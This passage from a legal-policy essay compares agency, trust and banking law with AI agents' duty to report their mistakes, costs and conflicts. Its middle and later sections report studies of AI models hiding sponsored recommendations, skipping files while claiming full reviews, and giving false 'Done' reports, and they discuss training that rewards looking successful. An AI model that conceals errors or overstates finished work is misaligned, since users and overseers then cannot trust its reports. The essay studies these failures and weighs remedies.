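The computing budget is harder to account for than the card, because the principal has little idea what the job should cost. Providers commonly charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Bai and colleagues found a thirtyfold spread in token use between runs of one coding task. At a constant price per token, a job that cost $2 on one run could cost $60 on another.

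Section 670 of the German Civil Code offers a test for such bills by requiring the principal to reimburse expenses that the agent was entitled to consider necessary in the circumstances. The agent may therefore recover money that turned out to be wasted if spending it looked necessary at the time, so an expensive run is not automatically improper. But *Duties between Agent and Principal* (2014), a Lumen Learning textbook chapter, says that an agent must not spend the principal's money on efforts that are clearly in vain. Agents also cannot recover expenses that their own misconduct caused.

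To apply these rules, the user needs an itemized account. The company that sells the tokens often also measures their use, and it earns more from a wasteful run than from an efficient one. Its report should separate useful work from failed attempts and include the tokens used by subagents. If the secretary of the rowing club gets a bill that reads "usage: $60", she can only pay it or complain, but if the bill lists "$4 for writing the program, $56 for 140 attempts to install the same library", she can ask why the AI agent did not stop after the third attempt.

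## Disclosing one's own mistakes and conflicts of interest

When the AI agent's bill lists 140 failed attempts to install one library, the secretary of the rowing club can see that the agent wasted $56 of the club's money. A human contractor would be tempted to hide those attempts in a single total. An agent who has made a mistake is usually better off if the principal never finds out, because she may want her money back or a different agent. The law is divided on whether the agent has to tell her about the mistake.

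### Why most English employees may keep quiet

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Bell v Lever Bros Ltd* (1931). Lever Brothers owned 99.5 per cent of the Niger Company, a heavily loss-making trader in cocoa and other West African products. In 1923 Lever Brothers recruited Ernest Bell, a senior London banker, and Walter Snelling, an accountant, to turn the business round. In March 1929 it agreed with both men to end their service early and paid Bell £30,000 in compensation. According to the case summary *Horcal Ltd v Gatland*, Lever Brothers then discovered that Bell had made secret profits at Niger's expense. It sued to recover its money and won at trial and in the Court of Appeal, but lost in the House of Lords.

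*A Director's Duty to Confess* (Ho and Lee, 2007) explains that courts have since taken *Bell v Lever Brothers* to mean that an employee has no general duty to reveal his own misconduct, even when he is about to sign a termination agreement. This is because people who make a contract do not usually have to volunteer facts that would hurt them. The judgment, as quoted in the case summary *Contract*, gives partnership and insurance as the main exceptions, apart from special fiduciary relationships. Insurance is an exception because an insurer knows little about a risk except what the applicant tells it. Bell was also a director and the chairman of Niger, but he made his termination agreement with Lever Brothers, his employer.

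In *Ranson v Customer Systems PLC* (2012), reproduced by Employment Cases Update, the Court of Appeal defended the rule more fully. Jeremy Ranson joined a software consultancy straight from university and rose to manage 59 per cent of its revenue. Shortly before he left to set up his own firm, he took a client's IT manager out to dinner in the hope of future work. Two days before he left, his new firm won its first order, for ten days' work at £800 a day. The trial judge held that he should have told his employer about the dinner and the order. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because nothing in the contract he had signed as a graduate recruit required it. An employee must have regard to the employer's interests but, unlike a fiduciary, need not put them above his own.

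The rule can protect people who have done nothing wrong. K&L Gates' *No Implied Duty to Disclose Allegations of Misconduct* (2015) describes the case of a tutor who had two jobs. A college suspended him from one of them after a pupil made an allegation against him, but he had no implied duty to tell his other employer.

An employment contract can require employees to report their own wrongdoing. Mr Dymoke, mentioned in the *Ranson* judgment, had a contract that required him to tell the board everything he knew about the group's affairs, including his own attempts to lure colleagues and customers away. By contrast, Mr Tunnard, who worked for a helmet maker, had agreed only to advise on "competitor activity and pricing structures", so he did not have to reveal that he was designing a rival helmet in his spare time.

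A deployer's instructions to an AI agent work much like these contracts. "Report any problems with the code" resembles Tunnard's job description, because an AI agent could read it as covering only other people's errors. "Report every step you skipped or got wrong" is harder to read that way.

The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement, by contrast, makes every agent a fiduciary. At least for the rules on employers' liability, it defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls how the work is done. An employee who is an agent owes the duty to inform in § 8.11, and DeMott counts the agent's own conduct among the facts that may be material. Bell might therefore have found it harder to defend his silence under the Restatement.

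### Why a director had to confess

Fassihi was the sales director of Item Software, which was renegotiating an important contract with another company. As Armour and Conaglen recount in *Directorial Disclosure* (2005), he encouraged Item Software to raise its price while secretly trying to take the contract for himself, and neither of them got it.

In *Item Software v Fassihi* (2004), the Court of Appeal held Fassihi liable for Item Software's loss of a contract because his silence had caused it. The trial judge found that his bad advice to take a hard line had not caused the loss, since the company's managing director would have taken one anyway. But if the managing director had known what Fassihi was doing, the shock would have led him to accept the other company's terms.

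Lady Justice Arden relied on a duty that every director already had, to act in what he in good faith considers to be the company's best interests. Fassihi could not reasonably have believed that his company was better off not knowing about his plan. She did not want to create a separate duty to confess because she feared it would lead to "a proliferation of duties and arguments about their breadth".

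On Ho and Lee's reading, a director must disclose his misconduct only if he believes that the company would benefit from knowing about it. He cannot escape the duty just by denying this belief, because the court infers it from the facts. But if he failed to mention something without realising that it mattered, he has not breached this duty.

Two years later, an Australian judge, Justice Hollingworth, rejected the reasoning in *Fassihi*. She held that fiduciary duties forbid certain conduct, such as taking secret profits, but do not require positive acts such as confessing. In England, Justice Etherton adopted Arden's approach the same year. Ho and Lee defend the result in *Fassihi* on the narrower ground that a director must not act intending to harm the company.

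None of these versions helps engineers much. Arden's test depends on what the director honestly believed, and Ho and Lee's depends on what he intended. Nobody can reliably establish either for an AI agent. A test that excuses unconscious omissions might also excuse most of an AI agent's omissions.

### The test for lawyers

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 relies less on the agent's state of mind. JD Supra's *ABA Explains When a Lawyer Must Tell a Client About a Mistake* dates it to 17 April 2018. The opinion requires a lawyer who believes he or she may have made a material error to tell a current client about it, but the lawyer's own view does not settle whether the error is material. ABA Journal's *Lawyers must inform current clients when they make material errors* traces this duty to Model Rule 1.4, the rule on keeping clients informed. A client who does not know that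 her lawyer missed a deadline cannot make a sensible decision about her case.

According to McGuireWoods' *ABA-481*, an error is material if a disinterested lawyer would conclude that it is reasonably likely to harm the client, or if it would reasonably cause the client to consider ending the relationship even without harm. Suppose a lawyer emails a client's file to a stranger, who deletes it unread. The client has lost nothing but may well consider changing lawyers. A misspelt street name in a covering letter would normally meet neither condition.

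A lawyer's duty to disclose an error does not depend on whether the client could sue. The Law for Lawyers Today (2018) quotes the opinion's explanation that an error can damage a client's case even if the client could never prove malpractice. The lawyer must tell the client promptly, though how promptly depends on the circumstances.

The test suits AI agents well. The person who made a mistake is a poor judge of how much it matters, so the opinion uses a disinterested lawyer's view instead. A deployer can similarly have a separate program or a second model compare the AI agent's report with its records, without having to determine what the AI agent believed. The part of the test about ending the relationship is useful because users constantly decide how much to trust the software. If the rowing club's AI agent had opened a folder of members' medical notes by mistake and closed it again, the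 secretary would have reason to restrict its access before the next job.

Under the opinion, a lawyer who discovers an error after the relationship has ended need not tell the former client, because Rule 1.4 does not mention former clients. This limit should not carry over to AI agents. The Law for Lawyers Today notes that the Model Rules do not settle whether someone who uses a lawyer occasionally is still a client between jobs, and most users of AI agents are in that position. Suppose the AI agent finished the renewal program in March, and in October the deployer discovers that this version of the agent often misreads dates. The secretary may not have used the agent for months, but the program is still sending letters. The deployer has her email address and should warn her.

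### Getting consent to a conflict of interest

An agent often knows about a conflict of interest in advance and can disclose it while the principal can still refuse to go ahead, but it usually discovers a mistake after making it, when the principal can only limit the damage.

Under § 8.06 of the Restatement, conduct that would otherwise be disloyal is not a breach if the principal consents to it. When seeking that consent, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly with the principal and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The agent can leave out facts the principal has indicated she already knows or does not want to know. The consent must cover a particular transaction, or a specified type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the work.

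English law is similarly strict. The UK Supreme Court has said that informed consent is effective only after "full disclosure", a phrase from an 1874 judgment. Ho and Lee add that silence in this area is not usually a wrong in itself, but it deprives the agent of the defence of consent. An agent who has made a secret profit must therefore account for it to the principal.

In the record player example, the shopping assistant chose a $350 model because the shop paid the assistant's provider a commission. Under § 8.06, the customer's consent would count only if she knew before the purchase about the commission and that another shop sold the identical model for $300. If the assistant asked only whether she minded the provider earning a commission, she might well say no, since she would assume that the shop was paying for it. That consent would not count, because the assistant had left out the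 fact most likely to change her answer.

A customer who buys something every week will not want to be asked each time whether the assistant may choose a shop that pays commission. She could agree in advance that it may do so if the shop's price is no higher than anyone else's. This consent covers a specified type of transaction, and she can understand what she is accepting. A vague notice in the terms of service is much less likely to be enough, because she would not learn from it that she may pay more.

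An agent who acts for both sides of a deal must tell each side so, and under § 8.06 must also give each the facts that would reasonably affect their judgment. If the provider had undertaken to act for the shop as well as the customer, telling only the shop about the arrangement would not satisfy this duty.

Language models do not seem to make these disclosures unprompted. In the study by Addison Wu and colleagues, most of the 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper ones and concealed the sponsorship by omission and slant. A check for false statements would have missed this concealment, but a check under § 8.06 would catch it because the customer did not receive material facts.

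The models in that study served a company's commercial interest and had none of their own. Better training might make a model more likely to mention a commission, but the company can still tell it not to. The statute that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would therefore require companies to disclose referral fees. The company could also use ordinary code to display the commission and the lowest price found beside every recommendation, whatever the model writes.

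### Trained to look successful

An AI agent can learn to conceal its mistakes even though, unlike Bell and Fassihi, it has no salary or career to protect. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final message, it may score a confident claim that the job is finished higher than an honest admission that it isn't.

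OverclaimBench, a file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, measures how often reports conceal unfinished work. Its five jobs are planning a software team's work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The researchers ran each job twenty times with each of twelve models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The instructions did not pressure the AI agents to lie.

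In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent left a required file unread. Of those runs, 80.4 per cent ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the omission. Another model classified the reports using a list of the unread files. The table shows the share of planted defects that each group missed.

| What the AI agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
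| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

When AI agents falsely claimed a full review, they missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of complete reviews. Agents missed defects mainly because they had not read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2 per cent of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and only 1.8 per cent of the others. The false claims did not cause the misses, but they would have misled a user into thinking that nobody needed to look again.

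The AI agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, partly because more of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. Their users were still better off than those who received a false assurance, because they knew the review was incomplete and could finish it or hire someone else.

The models' reports misled in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, it disclosed this in 25 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 36, but it never left the subject out of its report. Grok-4.6 left it out in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs and made a false claim in only eight. *Bell* concerned silence, so it does not support an employee who says he did work that he skipped. Even the silent AI agents are hard to defend by analogy with *Bell*, because the user had asked how they scoped the review.

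The overall share of misleading reports ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, Smyth and colleagues found no sign that capability affected how honestly models reported incomplete work. They developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against Anthropic's models, although Opus 5 still had the lowest rate. Five jobs are too few to show how often AI agents mislead users in general, but other researchers have also found false self-reports in real coding sessions.

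### What training may have taught

Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the misleading reports, but tested neither. Graders may have rewarded convincing summaries as well as finished work because they could not tell them apart. Or the training tasks may have been too easy. If the model always finished the job before reporting success, it had no chance to learn that it should report success only when the job is finished. The misleading reports would appear only later, when a user gave it sixty tedious files.

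OpenAI's experience supports the first explanation. An earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, which the company attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models, released after this work, still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of incomplete runs. That does not prove the training was useless, since nobody knows how these models would have done without it. It may have taught them to admit that a task is impossible, but not to admit that they skipped part of a possible one.

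The two explanations call for different remedies. If graders cannot see what the model did, developers should let them compare its report with the record of its actions. If the training tasks were too easy, developers need longer ones, so that some runs stop early and the model practices reporting unfinished work. In both cases, developers should check admissions as well as claims of success. A model rewarded for every admission may learn to confess to errors it never made, and the user would then waste time looking for them.

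### Whether software deserves the same excuse

English law lets employees keep quiet mainly because they are entitled to interests of their own. Ranson could plan his next career while working for his old employer, and a duty to report every step would have made that harder. An AI agent has no next career, and the user gains nothing from letting it protect its reputation, so this reason for silence doesn't apply to it.

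A company that sells an AI agent has its own interest in what the agent discloses, because frequent reports of mistakes may drive away customers and could be used against the company in court. Under the general rule in *Bell*, the company could argue that it is an ordinary party to a contract and need not volunteer its product's failures. This argument has some force in England if the company is not the user's fiduciary and has not promised to report errors, but it would not excuse the company if the agent falsely reported that the work was complete.

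*Ranson* suggests an answer, since a contract can impose the duty that the law does not imply. A large business can insist on a clause requiring the provider to report material errors, as Dymoke's employer did. The secretary of a rowing club has to accept the provider's standard terms, so she would need a statute for the same protection.

Arden's concern about a proliferation of duties also applies to AI agents. If an agent reported every mistyped command and every search that found nothing, the secretary would stop reading and might miss the warning about the dates. The test in Opinion 481 gives a reasonable limit. The agent can correct a mistyped command without mentioning it, but it should tell her about the 140 failed installations, because they cost the club $56 and might lead her to choose another product.

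## What the principal must do with a report

Suppose the AI agent tells the secretary of the rowing club about the 140 failed installations, and she pays the bill without comment. If she asks for the $56 back a year later, the provider will answer that she knew about the failures when she paid. A report protects its recipient, but it also shifts risk to them, because they can now object and may lose the right to do so if they wait. American law has rules on when the recipient loses that right for unauthorised acts, trustees' accounts and bank statements.

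### Approving an act afterwards

Suppose the owner of the rented flat has forbidden leases of more than a year, and her manager signs a two-year lease with a tenant. She can still adopt the lease by ratification, which § 4.01 of the 2006 Restatement defines as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The lease then has the same effect as if the manager had been authorized to sign it.

She can ratify in words, by writing back "well done", or by conduct that makes sense only if she accepts the lease. Nelson (2019), in *Shyriaa Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc*, a federal appeal about debt collectors, takes an example from the Restatement. A salesman with no authority to make public statements for a used-car dealer defames a competitor on television, and the dealer ratifies the defamation by congratulating him on his appearance. A principal who knows the material facts can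 also ratify by keeping the benefits, or by staying silent when the agent is likely to take silence for approval.

Under § 4.06, however, a principal is not bound by her approval if she did not know the material facts and did not realise that she was missing any. If the manager told the owner about the two-year lease but not that he had promised the tenant a new kitchen, her "well done" would not count as ratification. Section 2314 of the California Civil Code similarly allows a principal to rescind a ratification that she made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts.

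The approval must also be specific. DeMott's *Ratification* discusses *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer settled an injured motorist's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then recovered the same amount from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other motorist's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's money. The Colorado court would not accept this without further inquiry into the facts, because nothing the client had signed indicated that taking the money would approve the settlement.

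Ratification usually releases the agent from liability to the principal as well. In the United States, DeMott explains, it waives the principal's claims against the agent and restores the agent's right to commission. But a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss keeps her claims. If an agent lends out her money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt, she can claim in the bankruptcy and still hold the agent liable. French and Belgian law are more flexible and let a principal ratify while expressly reserving her rights against the agent. Users of AI agents need the same option. The secretary may want to keep a program that mostly works without giving up her complaint about the trial the AI agent skipped.

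Legal systems also differ on what the principal's silence means for the other party to the contract. In Germany, that party can demand to know whether the principal ratifies, and if she does not reply within two weeks, her silence counts as a refusal. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law treated an unanswered request as approval, but a later version reversed this.

### Warning signs

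A principal cannot rely on her ignorance of facts she chose not to investigate. Ikuta (2018), in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, repeats the Restatement's example of an agent who buys a chandelier without authority. If the principal knows that the chandelier came from an old building and approves the purchase without inspecting it, she takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. The test is whether she knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

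In *Kristensen*, a marketing company called Click Media had hired another firm, AC Referral, to find customers for payday lenders. AC Referral illegally sent people advertising texts without their consent. Its contract with Click Media allowed text messages and required it to obey the law on them. The court held that Click Media had not ratified the illegal texts, because text-message marketing was commonplace and knowing about it gave the company no reason to suspect a breach.

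The principal in *Henderson* knew much more. USA Funds owned student loans and left their collection to a servicing company, which hired debt collectors. USA Funds had access to daily, weekly and monthly reports on the collectors' performance. Its audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010 found that collectors had called borrowers on numbers the borrowers had not agreed to be called on. USA Funds noted "improper collection practices" and recommended corrective action. But it did not object when the servicer kept using the same collectors, and it kept taking the payments. The majority held that a jury could find ratification. One judge dissented, and the decision only sent the case back for further proceedings.

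The two decisions give principals a reason not to look for problems. USA Funds might have been safer if it had never audited anyone, while Click Media asked few questions and won. The rule against wilful ignorance only partly corrects this, because it applies only to a principal who has already seen something suspicious. A business that deploys AI agents could stop reading their logs for the same reason. Ratification is therefore a better guide to what a recipient accepts than to how hard an organisation should look for problems.

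Even the standard of knowledge varies. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction from the court that decided both cases, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. A North Carolina jury instruction lets jurors treat the principal as knowing whatever a person of ordinary intelligence would have inferred, though it does not require her to investigate. The second standard is more realistic for a busy reader of reports, who will rarely know everything but can be expected to draw obvious conclusions.

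### Accounts and statements that nobody questions

Many reports only give the recipient figures to check and describe no unauthorised act. In *Duty to Account and Inform*, Lewis imagines a trustee who looks after a house for a beneficiary. At an accounting, he tells her that the house is losing value and that he has therefore reduced the insurance. She does not object, and the court approves the account. If the house later burns down, she may be unable to sue him for underinsuring it.

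She could have falsified or surcharged the account while it was open. Once she and the court have accepted it, it protects the trustee, but only for the facts he disclosed. If he had merely listed a smaller premium among forty other expenses, she could fairly say that she had never accepted the reduced cover. Lewis adds that the account does not protect a trustee who misrepresents vital facts, or bind a beneficiary who lacks the capacity to understand it.

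The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many American states have enacted, limits how long a beneficiary has to sue after a trustee sends a report. Under § 1005, as it stands in the Maine Legislature's *Limitation of action against trustee*, she has one year to sue for breach of trust if the report adequately discloses a possible claim and tells her how long she has to bring it. The year starts on the day the trustee sends the report, even if she doesn't read it.

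The trustee must meet both conditions. McLane's *Probate Litigation Quiz*, a law firm's quiz on New Hampshire's version, describes a trustee who admits a misappropriation but does not mention the time limit, so the beneficiary can still sue five years later. The requirement to mention the time limit would be easy to copy for AI agents, whose messages could state how long the user has to reject a change or ask for a refund.

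States differ on what counts as adequate disclosure. The West Virginia Legislature's *Limitation of action against trustee* requires the report to contain enough information that the beneficiary knows, or should know, of the potential claim. Under the Utah Code's *Limitation of action against trustee* (2025), which allows only six months to sue, a report is adequate if it should have led her to inquire. An account showing that a house sold for half its last valuation should make her ask questions, so in Utah the six months would probably start to run. A trustee in West Virginia might have to show more, for instance that the account named the buyer as his brother. West Virginia's test is safer to borrow for AI agents, because their users often do not know enough about the work to tell which oddities to ask about.

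Bank customers have the most detailed duty to check. Section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind the commercial law of the American states, covers forged and altered cheques. A bank that sends a statement must give the customer enough information to identify the cheques it paid, and can do so by listing the number, amount and date of each. The customer must then examine the statement with reasonable promptness. If she should have discovered an unauthorised payment from the statement, she must promptly tell the bank.

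Suppose the café's bookkeeper forges the owner's signature on four cheques. On 1 March the bank sends a statement listing the first. The owner leaves it in a drawer until 30 April, when she finds and reports all four. The section gives a customer a reasonable time, up to 30 days, before she starts to bear the cost of later forgeries by the same person. If a court allows her the full 30 days and the bank paid in good faith, the losses fall as follows.

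| Date the bank paid | Amount | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | $400 | The bank, unless it proves that her delay caused it a loss |
| 20 March | $600 | The bank |
| 10 April | $900 | The owner |
| 25 April | $1,100 | The owner |

The owner bears $2,000 because the bank could have stopped the April cheques if she had read the March statement in time. If the bank's carelessness also contributed substantially to the loss, perhaps because it paid a cheque with a plainly wrong signature, the court divides the loss by fault. A bank that was 40 per cent to blame would pay $800 of the $2,000. A customer who doesn't report the forgery within a year of receiving the statement loses her claim even if the bank was careless.

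Under all these rules, silence is binding only after an adequate report, meaning one that would have let an ordinary recipient see the problem. Even the one-year limit on forged cheques runs from a statement that showed the payment. So the secretary gives up nothing by paying a bill that reads "usage: $60", but she has a much weaker case for a refund if she pays the itemised bill without complaint.

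### Giving up the right to an account

An agent might avoid all this by getting the principal to agree in advance that she needs no reports. In *Raak v. Raak* (1988), a Michigan Court of Appeals case, Berdena Raak was a widow in her late seventies whose husband had managed all the couple's money. After he died, her children took control of about $104,600 of her assets, besides her house and a collection of antique dolls. In 1983 she signed a trust agreement that made them trustees. Paragraph 7 provided that, because of the control she had kept, they "need keep no accounts" while she was alive and not disabled.

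A year later she asked the court to appoint a conservator to manage her affairs, and she revoked the trust. The children gave the conservator, a bank, $32,579, but about $70,000 was missing. When she and the bank asked for an account, the children relied on paragraph 7. Mrs Raak then said she no longer wanted an account and did not care where the money had gone, but the probate judge refused to end the conservatorship. He thought the clause might excuse formal accounts, but could not believe it excused the children from giving "an idea of what happened to the money".

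The Michigan Court of Appeals agreed. A clause can relieve trustees of keeping formal accounts and sending regular reports, but not of the duty to account when a beneficiary takes them to court. The judges quoted a trusts treatise that calls a trust without accountability a contradiction. A beneficiary who cannot get an account cannot find out whether the trustee has breached the trust, so her other rights are worthless.

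*Raak* concerns trusts, whereas agency law leaves the parties freer to dispense with accounts. A principal also usually has more control over an agent than a beneficiary has over a trustee. But paragraph 7 relied on that kind of control, which did not help Mrs Raak find her $70,000. The reasoning in *Raak* therefore also applies to anyone who holds another person's property, and to the companies behind an AI agent.

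Waiving routine reports is different from waiving the means of finding out what the agent did. The secretary should be free to switch off the weekly summary from her AI agent, but a provider should not be able to use its standard terms to take away her access to the log when money has gone missing. A provider that relies on such a waiver also cannot treat her silence as approval, because it has sent her nothing she could have objected to.

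### How much a user should check

A bank customer can check her statement because she knows which cheques she signed. Users of AI agents often lack such knowledge of the work, and the agents' reports are much less reliable than bank statements. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from developers' real sessions with coding agents against the records of the preceding work. They found that 162 of the reports (37.24 per cent) made at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 100 of these made two or more.

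The developers worked on public projects and had agreed to have their sessions logged, so the figure may not hold for other users. Yang and colleagues present it as a description of their sample. Even so, these reports came from ordinary work, whereas OverclaimBench used jobs designed to be awkward.

False claims often came with real work. In one session, an AI agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The developer noticed only because the original request still showed conflicts. Checking the test results would not have revealed the mistake, because the tests had passed. Of 339 claims that users challenged and the AI agents then admitted or corrected, 69.3 per cent overstated what the work had achieved.

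Objecting also takes time. Across nearly 300 challenged cases, settling the matter took a median of three further user turns and 5.57 minutes of recorded time. A few long disputes raise the averages to 4.3 turns and 12.71 minutes. The minutes cover the AI agent's responses and tool use, including waiting, but not the gaps before the user's next message, so they do not measure the user's own labour. They also start only after the user has found something to challenge. The study did not measure the effort of finding the error, which matters more to anyone deciding how much review to demand.

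Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, give some reason to think that supervising AI agents takes a lot of work. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of AI agents that had not carried out a task as the user expected. They found 6,623 such failures, and the AI agent had misreported its own actions in 10.3 per cent of them. This is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often AI agents misreport. One user complained that supervising the software took several times longer than doing the job alone.

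The researchers then showed 73 experienced users written scenarios of 23 kinds of failure. Participants expected the kinds they considered more serious to be harder to notice, and misreported actions were among those they judged both serious and hard to notice. These are opinions about scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. The study also found that people remember failures badly. When asked to describe one from memory, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific account that qualified, and how often participants named each kind was unrelated to how many recognised it after reading an example. A provider that has received no complaint therefore has little evidence that its report was right.

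Software can do part of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that picks out each claim in a report and compares it with the record. It caught 86.98 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged as unfaithful were in fact unfaithful. These figures are more useful to a user than its macro-F1 score, which combines the two measures for unfaithful claims and averages the result with the equivalent score for faithful claims. The checker's macro-F1 was 93.06 per cent, against 80.42 per cent for the same model when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

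So the checker missed about 13 per cent of the unfaithful claims. The true figure could be higher, because Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the checker. The checker examines claims, so it is not designed to find a fact that the AI agent left out, such as the commission on the record player. It also needs the full record of the work, which the deployer has but the user may not. The deployer should therefore run such a check before sending the report, and treat it as an aid.

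The rule for bank statements suggests how to divide the rest. The café owner must look for cheques she did not write, but need not inspect the bank's computers. Similarly, we can expect the secretary to open a sample letter and notice that Zoë's name is wrong, because she knows her members. If the AI agent tells her that it reads 03/04/2027 as 3 April, we can also expect her to object, because she knows how the club writes its dates. But we should not expect her to find that assumption by reading the program.

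Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on the claims that determine what they accept or put into use. For the secretary, this means checking before the first run that the letters will go to the right people. They also want an AI agent to report what it tested, under what conditions, and what it has not verified. The secretary could read "I tested the program on three invented members, and have not yet run last year's list" in five seconds and know where to look.

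### Clicking "approve"

Many AI agents ask for approval with a button. If the secretary clicks it before the AI agent acts, she gives permission in advance. Her click should be read reasonably, like any other instruction, so it covers the action described beside the button and its ordinary details, but not a different action. Yet Mittal and colleagues found users complaining that an AI agent had departed from a plan they had approved.

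If she clicks after the work is finished, the click resembles ratification. Section 4.03 requires an act by someone who is an agent or claims to be one, so the doctrine does not apply directly to software. But § 4.06 is a good test of what her approval should mean in a dispute with the provider.

Suppose the AI agent reports that the renewal program is ready without mentioning that it skipped the trial, and the secretary clicks "approve". She has not accepted the lack of a trial, because she did not know about it and had no reason to suspect it. If the message had begun with "I did not run the trial on last year's list", she would have accepted it by clicking. If that sentence appeared only on line 3,000 of an attached log, she should be treated as if she had not been told, because a reasonable secretary would not look there.

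The outcome is less clear when the secretary clicks without opening the message. A principal who ratifies knowing that she lacks the facts takes the risk, and the secretary knows that she has not read the report. The provider could argue that she has accepted everything. A fairer reading is that she takes only the risk of what a reader would have found in the message, not of what the AI agent left out, since reading the message would not have revealed it.

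General knowledge that AI agents make false claims probably does not put every user on notice, though the provider might also argue that it does. In *Kristensen*, general knowledge about a common activity did not oblige Click Media to investigate. If such knowledge were enough, a provider could shift the whole risk to its customers with a line at the bottom of the screen warning that AI can make mistakes. But if the secretary has already caught this AI agent twice claiming tests it never ran, she is closer to USA Funds and should ask for the test results before she clicks.

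A deployer that wants the click to count as approval should list the departures from the principal's instructions next to the button and let her accept or reject each one. She could then keep the new library and still insist on the trial. The deployer should also store a copy of the screen as she saw it, because in any later dispute both sides will need to establish what she knew when she clicked.

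## Who bears the loss when a human agent's report is incomplete

A principal who approved an agent's work without knowing the material facts can usually still complain, but she also needs someone to pay for her loss. An incomplete report can lead to two disputes. If her agent knew the facts, she usually loses the dispute with an outsider, such as a seller or a bank. She may still win the dispute with the agent.

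### Disputes with outsiders

Courts usually decide a dispute between the principal and an outsider by imputation, which treats the agent's knowledge as the principal's. Section 5.03 of the 2006 Restatement imputes a fact to the principal if the agent knows it or has reason to know it, and if it is material to the agent's duties. Under this rule, Isabella took her land subject to a lien that only her agent, Bernard, knew about. The American Law Institute reports a federal appeal in which the court applied the rule to homeowners whose roofers had opened packs of shingles with the manufacturer's terms of sale printed on the packaging. The roofers' notice of those terms counted as the homeowners' own.

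Under section 2332 of California's Civil Code (reproduced by FindLaw), the principal has notice of anything the agent knows and should pass on if acting in good faith and with ordinary care. A fact the agent must report therefore counts against the principal even if the agent never reports it.

In *Daley v. Irwin* (California Court of Appeal, 1925), a farmer named Daley bought barley seed that Irwin & Co. had promised was clean. He told his four drivers to plough and sow, then left the ranch for three weeks. The barley was so dirty that it would not run through the seed drills. The drivers complained to the truckmen who delivered it, but nobody told Daley, and the drivers kept planting. When he came back, he stopped them and bought seed elsewhere.

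The court held that the drivers were Daley's agents in fetching and sowing the seed. They had a duty to inform him, and they could have refused the barley or stopped work. Their knowledge counted as his, so he could not recover consequential damages, the further losses from using bad seed. He did not have to pay the $1,275.01 price of 292 sacks, because the jury had found them worthless.

Dalley's theory offers a defence of leaving most of the loss with the farmer, which may seem unfair because the seller broke its promise. She argues that using an agent should not change the legal consequences of what a person does. If the farmer had done the sowing himself, he would have seen the dirt in the first sack, and he could hardly have blamed the seller for losses from sowing the rest. His absence should not increase what the seller owes. On Dalley's view, a principal is responsible because she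 appointed an agent at all, whether or not she chose a bad one, so proving that he had picked his drivers carefully would not have helped the farmer.

In principle he could have claimed his losses from the drivers, who had failed to tell him about the seed, but four farm workers probably could not have paid.

The rule that imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal has an exception for agents who act against the principal. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes it as covering knowledge that the agent acquires in a course of conduct "entirely adverse to the principal". If one of the drivers had been stealing clean barley and replacing it with sweepings, nobody would expect him to report it. Section 5.04 of the Restatement contains a version of the exception, but still imputes the agent's knowledge where necessary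 to protect an outsider who dealt with the principal in good faith.

The word "entirely" makes the exception narrow. DeMott cites a case in which a bankrupt construction company's trustee sued an employee who had joined a fraudulent overbilling scheme. The employee had profited personally, but the scheme was not entirely adverse to the company, so he could raise the company's own part in the fraud as a defence. An agent who leaves something out of a report from laziness or embarrassment is normally still doing the principal's work, so the exception will rarely help the principal.

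### Disputes between principal and agent

An agent cannot normally use imputation, the rule that a principal is deemed to know whatever his agent knows, against his own principal. DeMott describes *Zendejas v. Redman* (2016), in which a father hired an agent to find a horse for his son. The agent found one but withheld material facts about its history and did not mention that he was also selling it for its owner. The horse proved untrainable, and the father sued. The agent argued that his own knowledge was imputed to the father, so the father could not have relied on what the agent told him. The court rejected this because imputation protects only outsiders who deal with the principal through the agent.

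To recover from the agent, the principal has to show that the agent breached a duty and that the breach caused a loss. This is easiest when the agent has mishandled money. According to vLex's *Agency Actions*, a chapter on Texas law, an agent with authority only to collect money is liable for any of it that he spends. If he sends it to the principal by a route she has not authorised, he bears the risk of its loss.

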